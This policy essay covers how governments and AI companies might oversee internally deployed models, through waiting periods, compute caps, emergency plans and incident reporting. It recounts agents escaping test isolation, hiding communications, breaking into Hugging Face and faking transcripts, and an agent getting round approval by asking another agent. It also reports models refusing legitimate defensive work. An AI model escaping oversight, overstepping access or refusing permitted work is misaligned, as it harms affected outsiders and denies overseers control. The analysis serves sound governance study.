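Governments could also get access to internal models by offering companies something they want. In 2025, Acharya and Delaney proposed that the US government widen its evaluations of internal AI systems and give developers intelligence support in return. For example, an intelligence agency could warn a company that foreign hackers were targeting its contractors. Stix and colleagues similarly suggest that companies could share information about internal deployment in exchange for help with energy and security.

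An exchange like this could start before Congress passes a law, and it gives companies a reason to cooperate. It also makes sense to help a developer protect an unreleased model that it lets government testers see. However, a company can leave a voluntary exchange, and its reason to leave is strongest when it has just discovered something alarming about its own model.

Help with security is safer to offer than extra electricity, because it makes theft harder whether or not the company's models are well behaved. Extra electricity would let a developer train larger models and run more agents, so the government would speed up the work it wanted time to examine. It could reduce this problem by supplying electricity only while embedded evaluators had full access. But the threat to cut off the supply would be much weaker once government agencies relied on the same data centres for their own work.

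## Waiting periods and caps on using new models for AI research

Some proposals restrict AI research itself, so that governments can act without anyone first judging a particular model to be dangerous. Under a waiting period, a company that has trained a significantly stronger model must wait a fixed time before using it to improve later models, however safe it seems. Under a compute cap, a company may use only a limited share of its computing power to make its models more capable.

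Much of the detailed work on these rules comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Others dispute this. A fixed rule could take effect before that problem is solved. As a stopgap, Westover suggests a six-month wait, a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research, or a deep cut in the computing power that companies use for that research.

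Fixed rules are also harder to abuse. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, points out that a government can't easily turn a limit on computing power against a company it dislikes, because the same limit applies to every frontier company. The disadvantage is that a harmless model has to wait as long as a dangerous one. The dangerous one also becomes available when the time is up, so a company would still need to test its models.

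### How a waiting period works

Amodei wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, a term that covers a wide range of activities. At one end, companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data, which Amodei considers unremarkable. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may be capable of this soon and that no company should let it happen.

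The waiting period is meant to draw a line between these extremes. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff can still use the model for other work meanwhile.

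Suppose, for illustration, that a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days. The table shows how different waits would affect its researchers.

| Wait after training | Share of the time the newest model is off limits | Average age of the newest model researchers may use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 days |
| 14 days | 16% | 59 days |
| 60 days | 67% | 105 days |
| 90 days | 100% | 135 days |
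| 270 days | 100% | 315 days |

If a company finishes a new model every 90 days, a 90-day wait means its researchers always work one model behind the latest, and a 270-day wait means they work three behind.

A fixed waiting period has more effect as progress speeds up. If the company finished a new model every 30 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of research 47% of the time, and a 60-day wait would keep researchers two models behind. The AI Futures Project, which suggests a wait of about nine months, sees this as an advantage. People who doubt that AI will speed up research dramatically can accept the rule, because they expect it to have little effect.

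The wait also limits how quickly models can build on one another. If each model helps build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 successive models a year, even if training takes no time. A 60-day wait allows at most six, and a 90-day wait at most four. But a waiting period alone does not require people to take part in the research. After 90 days, a company could let the model build its successor unsupervised, so Amodei's "full" self-improvement could still happen, though more slowly.

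A long wait would let outsiders use a new model before its developer could use it for AI research. If a 60-day wait had begun on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, it would have ended on 25 April, 18 days after outside partners got the model. The AI Futures Project welcomes this because it gives society more time to respond to a model before that model speeds up development of the next one. It also delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

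### How much delay a wait might cause

In December 2026, Lifland published the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much these waits would delay two milestones: the full automation of AI research by systems as good as the best human researchers, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Policy | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
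|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Lifland calls these assumptions generous, because Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities and no law is likely to take effect that soon. A later or narrower rule would probably achieve less.

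Each figure is also the median of a wide distribution, so the true delay could be much shorter or longer. The result depends on how much a new model speeds up research compared with the one before it, which is hard to measure even inside a company. If the older model is nearly as useful, researchers lose very little time by waiting for the new one.

The pattern is more informative than the exact numbers. The delay to automated research is roughly as long as the wait, while the delay to the later milestone is about twice as long in the 14-day case. This is probably because a model that arrives late also starts helping with its successor late, so the delays accumulate.

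For comparison, Anthropic also recently delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei called the delay very substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under Lifland's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

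A six-week delay can have such a small effect because research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a "software overhang", a stock of improvements that researchers have found but not yet used. When the training run starts, it benefits from all of them at once. Anthropic delayed the run mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment, and six weeks may be valuable for that, even though it isn't a good way to slow progress.

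### Compute caps

A compute cap slows AI research directly. AI companies divide their computing power between serving customers, running safeguards and doing research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving much of the computing power used for research to serving customers and safety work.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts by using 66% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. After the change, it uses 20% for research and 51% for customers. The research figures include a small amount of customer use that the company later trains on. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, by a year. This is much longer than the delay from Amodei's wait, but the cap is also much more drastic.

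How well a cap works depends on how much research needs computing power as opposed to ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

Labour here includes work by AI. If AI quadrupled the labour, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55) with the same computing power for experiments, and four times as fast if that computing power also quadrupled. METR attributed 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power to test their ideas, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to under half. This is an argument for restricting computing power as well as models.

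The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of the cut from 66% to 20%. If the cut affected only experiments, progress would fall to about 58% of its former speed. If AI agents did all the labour and their computing power fell in the same proportion, progress would fall to about 30%. A cap would therefore have more effect as agents replace staff. However, a company that doubled its total computing power could also double the computing power it uses for research under the same percentage cap, so a lasting limit might need to be an absolute amount.

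In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) doubts that caps on computing power alone would do much to slow algorithmic innovation. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing power each took to develop. Among the innovations that used significant resources, requirements doubled every year, so a cap might be more effective now than it would have been in the past.

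Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model of a company that can take computing power for safety research from customers or from capabilities research. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking the computing power from customers and doing most of the safety work early reduces it to 51%. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. But the model's regulator limits how long any capability may be delayed, so the result is weak evidence about a slowdown as long as Larsen and Dean's.

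The AI Futures Project's August proposal would reserve shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, for example 70% and 25%. Companies would have to publish the safety work, with a few exceptions. A company that secretly used the safety share for capabilities research would bear the whole cost and have to give the results to its competitors. Regulators would then have less need to judge whether an experiment is really about safety, which is often unclear.

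### Choosing between caps and waits

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the forecasters elifland and romeo (2026) compare caps with waiting periods, which they call lags, and with freezes, under which no model above a chosen level of capability may do AI research, however old it is. They judge caps to be about as good as lags or freezes, or slightly better, but say they could easily change their minds.

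A cap on computing power slows research immediately, because every experiment needs it, whether a person or an AI designed the experiment. A waiting period slows research less while people still do most of it, and more once models do. The AI Futures Project's modelling found the same pattern. Compared with reserving computing power for customers and safety, its nine-month wait allowed faster progress while models were weaker and slower progress once they were stronger.

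Setting politics aside, elifland and romeo would combine a waiting period with a cap. They think the difference between the two is small enough that advocates should support whichever is more feasible. The waiting period is probably more feasible at the moment, since Anthropic is already trying one and its chief executive wants a version in law. A company may also find it easier to withhold one model from its researchers for a few weeks than to give up most of their computing power.

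### Checking that a company complies

Enforcing a cap requires knowing what every chip is doing. Larsen and Dean would have companies log each job's user, running time and chip type, and classify it as capabilities research or something else. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and having an outside auditor verify them. The company would also describe a random sample of the projects it claimed had nothing to do with capabilities.

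Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of the company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% for research might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allowed.

Checking a waiting period requires much of the same information, though it looks simpler. According to Lifland, auditors would have to confirm that no research job is running the restricted model and that the company has no hidden computing power. They would also have to look beyond the company, because if it had already released the model, a contractor could do the research with the public version and send back the results. A company could also use a competitor's newest model while its own was off limits. The rule should therefore cover research with any restricted model, whoever trained it and wherever it runs.

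Auditors also need a definition of AI research. Anthropic's wording covers research "aimed at improving" capabilities, so a safety project that happened to make models more capable would probably be allowed. Dean and Larsen's much broader definition counts any work with a positive effect on capabilities. Researchers may be tempted to describe their work as safety research under the narrow definition, while the broad definition could ban useful safety work.

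The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. Exempting testing seems essential, because companies can't learn about a model during the wait if nobody uses it. Staff could also look for rare failures by using the model for ordinary engineering during the wait, provided that work didn't feed into training.

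### Which models count as significantly stronger

Amodei's proposal applies to a model with "significantly greater" capabilities, and a company will want to interpret those words narrowly. If a rule covered any model that scored at least five points higher than its predecessor on some index, a company could make four updates of three points each and end up with a model that scored 12 points higher, without ever triggering a waiting period.

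A waiting period can avoid the question of when an update becomes a new model by comparing each model with what the company had at a fixed time in the past. Under one version of elifland and romeo's lag, researchers may use only AI systems that are no more capable than those the company had trained by, say, 90 days earlier. The lag would therefore cover a series of updates that together exceed the earlier level. The rule would still need a measure of capability.

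Anthropic's 14-day wait also doesn't cover early versions of a model, because it begins after training and staff may use a model before training ends. Most of the serious incidents with Mythos Preview involved early versions. To work as intended, the restriction has to begin with the first usable version and last until 14 days after the final one.

OpenAI has proposed a measure that could help to define a stronger model. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends that companies compare their models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

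perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is about 2.1.

Pachocki wanted to set common limits that each company would promise not to exceed until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits of this general kind on 30 November. Although Pachocki's aim was not to set waiting periods, regulators could use the same number to decide when one applies, for example whenever a model's loss falls a set amount below that of the best model already cleared for research.

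Perplexity has an advantage over counting the computing power used in training. A company that finds a more efficient method can train a stronger model with the same computing power, and perplexity would show the improvement. A METR employee makes a similar point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but isn't sure that perplexity is exactly the right measure for setting the pace.

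Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and accounts for much of what makes models capable. Kaplan adds that loss is easy to game and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

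That last effect could make models less safe as well as harder to measure, because reinforcement learning can teach them to cheat, as it did with Mythos Preview.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress perplexity misses in reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of these downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' private models, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that private models may differ, especially if a limit made companies put all their effort into the later stages of training.

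Kaplan's objection rules out using perplexity alone to trigger a waiting period. A company could give an existing model much more reinforcement learning and use the far stronger result for research the same day, because its perplexity after pretraining would be unchanged. Regulators could instead start the wait when either perplexity or a capability index crossed a threshold. The AI Futures Project suggests including private tests in the index so that companies can't prepare for them. The threshold can be fairly low, since a mistaken wait deprives a company of only one model's help for a few weeks or months.

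### Whether 14 days is worth having

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's experiment almost absurdly small. If AI is beyond Anthropic's control after six more generations of Claude, and all progress stops during each 14-day wait, the waits would delay a possible catastrophe by only 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same.

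Häggström's calculation is generous to Anthropic, as he partly acknowledges, because the experiment gains even less time than his example suggests. Researchers keep working with the previous model during the 14 days, and Lifland estimates that the later milestone would be delayed by only about four weeks.

The better defence is that a trial can show whether a company can implement such a rule at all. Lifland considers 14 days "non-negligible" and thinks the practice is valuable in itself. In a trial, Anthropic would have to decide which models the rule covers and which projects count as research, and then keep 30,000 agents from using restricted models. If Congress later required a 90-day wait, regulators could start with the definitions Anthropic had used.

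A short trial, though, is a weak test of whether a company would put up with a long wait. Most researchers can postpone an experiment for two weeks, but fewer will wait three months while a competitor's model improves. Outsiders will also learn very little from the trial unless Anthropic publishes the date each wait began, the exceptions it allowed and any violations it found. METR's embedded evaluators could check those records against the logs.

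## Plans for emergencies involving internal models

Access rules, monitoring and waiting periods reduce the risk that an internal model will do serious harm, but all of them can fail. The last of Stix and colleagues' five recommendations is therefore a disaster resilience plan, in which a company and a government agree in advance how to respond to an emergency.

The company would first give a government agency its safety case for the model, at least when the model's abilities could threaten national security. Officials, the company, outside experts and government AI safety institutes would then write the plan together. It would name the people who must act, their powers and the "choke points" where they can contain a failure. For an internal model, these might include the software that starts jobs on the company's chips, the connection between its research computers and the internet, and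 the storage that holds the weights.

Planning in advance saves time during an emergency. An engineer who sees an agent misbehaving at 3 a.m. should already know who has the authority to stop an expensive training run and whether anyone has to notify the government.

Ideally, a government agency would hold the plan, investigate the cause of any incident and request remedies. An agency that could only request remedies would depend on the company's cooperation, so a law that let officials halt internal use, like the one Amodei supports, would make the plan much stronger. The agency would also need staff who can act quickly. Apollo Research's *Technical AI Governance* outlines a related proposal from April 2025, under which governments would build the capacity to track and contain national security threats from frontier AI.

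### What counts as an incident

Laws often define an incident by the harm it causes. Stix and colleagues instead define an incident as any event that invalidates the safety case or weakens a claim in it, and any incident would trigger the emergency plan.

Suppose 200 researchers use a model for coding and experiments, and the safety case claims that the model can't start a training run unless a person approves it. One morning, the security team discovers that the model got around this overnight by asking a second agent, which had wider permissions, to start a small run. The run did no damage, but the claim is false, so this is an incident. The response might go like this:

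| Time after discovery | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Head of security | Stops both agents and blocks all agents from starting training runs |
| 2 hours | Security team | Saves the logs and isolates the model that the run produced |
| 24 hours | Oversight board | Informs the agency and limits the research model to 20 testers |
| 1 week | Company and agency | Search for earlier unapproved runs and establish why the permissions failed |
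| After repairs | Oversight board | Restores access if new tests support a corrected claim |

The choke point in this example is the software that starts training runs. Blocking agents from using it causes little disruption, because people can still start runs themselves.

If the second agent had refused, the claim would still be true, but the company would have less reason to believe it. That attempt would therefore count as an incident too.

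A definition this broad could trigger the plan many times a day. Even at Mythos Preview's low rate of attempts to get around restrictions, a company whose staff generate 1.5 million outputs a day could see up to 150 such attempts. The plan therefore needs severity levels, so that a failed attempt leads to a quick review and a successful one stops the work.

The definition also works only if the safety case contains the right claims. Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview, for example, did not cover honest mistakes, so such a mistake might not contradict any of its claims.

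Even so, a rule based on claims would fill a gap. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

### Degrees of loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025), published by Apollo Research in November, distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

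The playbook sets the boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic damage. This is an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion. The playbook's reviewers searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the damage. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict.

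The playbook sets deviations aside and recommends the same measures for bounded and strict loss of control. It advises developers and governments to be wary of using AI systems in high-stakes settings, including AI research, and to give each system only the tools and permissions its task requires. If a system could nevertheless gain enough access to cause a catastrophe, they should also have strict monitoring and emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect. Such plans are mainly useful for bounded loss of control, because strict loss of control leaves no chance of recovery.

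A study of catastrophes can reasonably set deviations aside, but a company's emergency plan should cover them, because small failures are the ones a company can learn from. Even the playbook describes some as possible "canaries in the coal mine".

Economic damage is also a poor guide to urgency. The playbook uses the same cost estimate to measure how severe a scenario is and how hard it is to stop. An agent that had copied itself to outside servers and done nothing else yet would have caused almost no damage but might be very hard to stop.

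Stix and colleagues argue in the playbook that once AI systems have enough access to cause a catastrophe, society should assume that one will eventually happen, since even a system with the right goals can malfunction. That conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% every year, the chance of at least one over a century would be 63%. If the yearly chance started at 1% and halved each year, the total would never exceed 2%. Investigating small incidents is one way to reduce the yearly risk.

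*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes five warning levels. At Level 0, nobody has observed signs of loss of control in research, testing or production. This scale suits internal models better than a threshold based on cost, because a warning sign during a test can raise the level before anyone suffers a loss.

Governments are also preparing for attacks that use AI. California updated its cybersecurity roadmap in 2026 to help state agencies defend against such attacks, according to the California Governor's Office (2026). The roadmap may protect the state's own computers, but it doesn't help anyone stop a misbehaving model inside the company that built it.

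### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran the tests on isolated computers and switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. Agents found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages through internal software that staff had provided for another purpose. They then searched elsewhere for the test answers and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never intended to release was responsible for most of this activity.

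People at OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble well before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and gaining unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to a hacking test and found that its agents were using the internal software to communicate and to probe other systems. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the on-call staff advised that it wasn't necessary to stop the test.

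On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the software. Responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported a flaw to the software's developer. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, when the leaders of the response didn't yet know about the message board. By the next day, agents were online again and had built a new message board.

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. After another security alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own models were involved. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

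If OpenAI had written a safety case for these tests claiming that agents couldn't reach the internet or communicate with agents working on other tasks, the observations in late May would have disproved that claim about six weeks before the break-in. This would have been an incident under Stix and colleagues' definition, and the plan would have required someone to stop the tests and tell the leaders. If the team had failed to report what it saw, the alert on 27 June would have given the company another chance, two weeks before the break-in.

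A plan would also have failed if it had left on-call staff to judge how serious the situation was, because on 27 June they had many of the important facts and still let the test continue. A fixed rule to stop any test when an agent gets past its isolation would have helped more. Better monitoring would also have helped. OpenAI believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

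The plan should also cover help for victims. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails. Hugging Face then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Developers could arrange in advance for people defending other companies' systems to have access to models that will help them in an emergency.

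OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned models to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run, notify affected outsiders or approve a restart. This covers much of what Stix and colleagues want, except that the company, not a government agency, would hold the plan.

### When a company must report an incident

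A government can't act on an emergency plan if nobody tells it about the emergency. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, but the law may not have required it to.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines these by their results, such as a death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, which probably means physical property. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. The institute argues that the guidelines should cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

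The act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and the internal model wasn't on it. However, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, also took part. The institute thinks Sol's involvement is the more natural reason the duty applied, and that the report then had to cover the internal model as well. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. Apollo's broader reading of the act would make this argument harder to sustain.

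The state laws apply whether or not a model has been released. In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. From January 2027, New York's deadline will be 72 hours. This period can start as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states require a developer to alert an authority within 24 hours of discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use.

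The bigger problem is what counts as an incident. O’Melveny lists four kinds in California's law:

- Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk.
- Loss of control that results in death or injury.
- A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and its cost was probably far below the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage. Deception is the most plausible ground for reporting the break-in, because some agents faked their own transcripts. But the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which a company could easily dispute. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's version excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. That exception might not apply here, since the test was designed to measure hacking.

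| Question | EU | California | New York (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the usual deadline? | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Does the duty cover a model that the company never releases? | Uncertain | Yes, if training used more than 10^26 operations | Yes, if the company develops or operates it at least partly in New York |
| Would it cover a break-in like this one? | Probably, because a released model took part | Probably not | Probably not |

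Earlier reporting could have made a difference. If both state laws had been in force and had covered near misses, and OpenAI had discovered one on 27 June, its report to New York would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began. Its report to California would have been due on 12 July, a day after the break-in began.

A California executive order has since called for a definition that covers incidents like this one. The Institute for Law & AI recommends basing it on events that a company can observe, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not anyone is harmed. Developers would also report near misses, and the reporting duty would cover all their general-purpose models, including smaller ones and those still in training. The state could investigate incidents and send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness.

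These changes would bring the law much closer to Stix and colleagues' definition, and officials wouldn't have to check every event against a company's safety case. The changes would also reduce the reliance on companies' goodwill. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, and the company didn't report this to the AI Office.

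### Shutting down systems the company depends on

A company may discover an emergency in time but still hesitate to switch off a model that does much of the company's work. According to the playbook, stopping a system can also mean shutting down or replacing critical servers.

OpenAI's response shows how long a shutdown can take. Staff began stopping the hacking tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. By 23 July, they had reported shutting down all work involving the internal model's family, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. They also blocked research jobs from reaching the internet and removed the software that the agents had misused. OpenAI says the wider response, which included pausing some training, came at a significant cost and delayed its research.

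That model was only a research prototype. A model that writes most of a company's code would be much harder to shut down, especially if it also runs the monitors or helps repair the damage. After the break-in, OpenAI used its own models to search its critical systems for weaknesses. If responders hadn't trusted those models either, they would have had to work without them.

Somani and colleagues recommend rapid, flexible containment measures, clear rules for escalating a problem, and regular exercises. Flexibility helps because staff are more likely to act early if they can remove one permission or isolate one group of computers than if their only option is to stop everything.

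OpenAI is also working towards automatic shutdowns for the most severe problems. These would act faster than its current process, which allows up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and nobody would have to take the blame for interrupting an expensive run. However, they would stop some harmless work.

Companies should probably accept a lot of false alarms. Suppose each pause sets work back an hour, while an incident that nobody stops in time sets it back two weeks, as OpenAI's training pause did. Two weeks is 336 hours, so pausing is worthwhile if at least one alarm in 336 is real. Counting the harm to outsiders would justify even more false alarms.

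A company could also keep an older, well-tested model ready to take over essential work, and practise running for a day without its newest one. The exercise would show which systems depend on the newest model and which ones staff can no longer run themselves.

If a company's systems are compromised, responders need to clean them and replace any stolen credentials before switching to another model. On 19 July, agents running on an internal OpenAI model found material that earlier agents, running on a different model, had left behind, and used it to regain administrator access.

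## Disputed point: whether tests can show that a model is safe to use internally

Thresholds, approval gates and safety cases rely on tests to reveal a danger before a model does serious harm. The Hugging Face break-in raises doubts about whether tests can do this, because it happened during one. Supporters of waiting periods and compute caps want rules that still work when the tests are wrong. Amodei and others would rather use test results to decide which models to hold back.

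The two sides published their arguments on 30 November 2026, in Amodei's second essay on pacing and Westover's critique of safety cases.

### Blocking models whose safeguards lag

Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". In this view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can examine its internal workings, and whether anyone holds it back when something looks wrong. Amodei would therefore block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds before their safety and security have caught up. Lifland quotes this preference and disagrees with it.

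The think tank IFP proposes a milder "if-then" rule for automated AI research. Someone would identify in advance the research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to serving customers or making the research safer. A false alarm would do less harm than under an outright block, but someone would still have to notice when a company crossed a threshold.

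Westover calls the approach of blocking risky models "safety-case-based pacing". To deploy a model, a company has to argue convincingly that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

Westover argues that tests alone would be a bad way to set the pace of AI development, even if they were perfect. Suppose a "magic box" could correctly answer whether deploying a model in a particular way would cause direct harm. A company that relied only on the box could still build a model too dangerous to deploy and then have it, or the recipe for it, stolen. Rivals would also find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now makes a visible sacrifice. And stopping may take longer than anyone expects, so a company should start slowing down before it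 reaches the danger point, even if it knows where that point is.

The theft argument is weaker against Amodei's test than against a rule that covers only deployment, because his test includes security and also applies to training. The argument about stopping a model is stronger, because OpenAI needed ten days after the Hugging Face break-in to shut down every version of the model family involved.

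Westover's other main argument is that real tests are nothing like the magic box. Safety cases will rest on subjective judgments, companies will be under great pressure to continue, and auditors will probably approve models they should have blocked. The company would then carry on as dangerously as before, but with the auditors' approval. The point about subjective judgments has some support. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but reported that both it and the company's own researchers were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence on how much AI was speeding up research.

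Westover also lists the opposite danger, that safety cases might hold a company back for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first. Both outcomes are possible because, when a safety case is inconclusive, whoever is in charge at the time makes the decision.

### Where the two sides agree

The disagreement is narrower than the essays' titles suggest. Lifland supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and Amodei wants a waiting period as well as blocking powers. In August, the AI Futures Project wrote that risk-based pacing would be ideal if someone could implement it well. For example, it would reward a company for choosing a safer method that was ten times less efficient, whereas a fixed cap would not. The group objected that subjective assessments leave too much room for malice or incompetence.

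People at Anthropic don't claim that the tests can settle everything either. Kaplan cites the company's uncertainties about alignment as the reason to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

Their real disagreement is about what to do while the tests are inconclusive, and how long they will stay inconclusive. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland doesn't think anyone is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Häggström compares the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 km/h, and thinks the only sensible thing is to stop the car. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing down to 50, but after the second essay he decided 85 would have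 been more accurate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts that the same mixture of good engineering and moderate caution will be close to adequate for superintelligence. I think the dispute is best located in this difference between current and future systems, because a test can be good enough for a coding assistant but useless for a model that is better at testing than its examiners.

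### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a set of tests catches half of the models that have it. A model that passes still has about a 5% chance of being dangerous (0.05 ÷ 0.95), roughly half the risk before testing. To reduce that chance to about 1 in 1,000, the tests would have to catch 99% of dangerous models.

A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. If the same tests wrongly flag 5% of harmless models, a model that fails has a 53% chance of being dangerous, up from 10% before testing. An approval gate can therefore be useful for rejecting models even if it is a poor way to certify that they are safe.

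It is also very hard to show that tests catch 99% of dangerous models. To be 95% confident of it, testers would need to catch about 300 dangerous models in a row without a miss, and nobody has that many to test.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage research inside an AI company and confirmed no case of sabotage. A gate might use evidence like this, which is more relevant to internal deployment than a test of how a model treats customers. But the result applies only to situations like the ones the testers thought of, and the worst surprises of 2026 came from situations that testers had not anticipated.

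### Four break-ins that testing didn't predict

The best-documented surprises are the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic published a detailed assessment of them in September. Each began as a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Four models took part in seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

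In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target.

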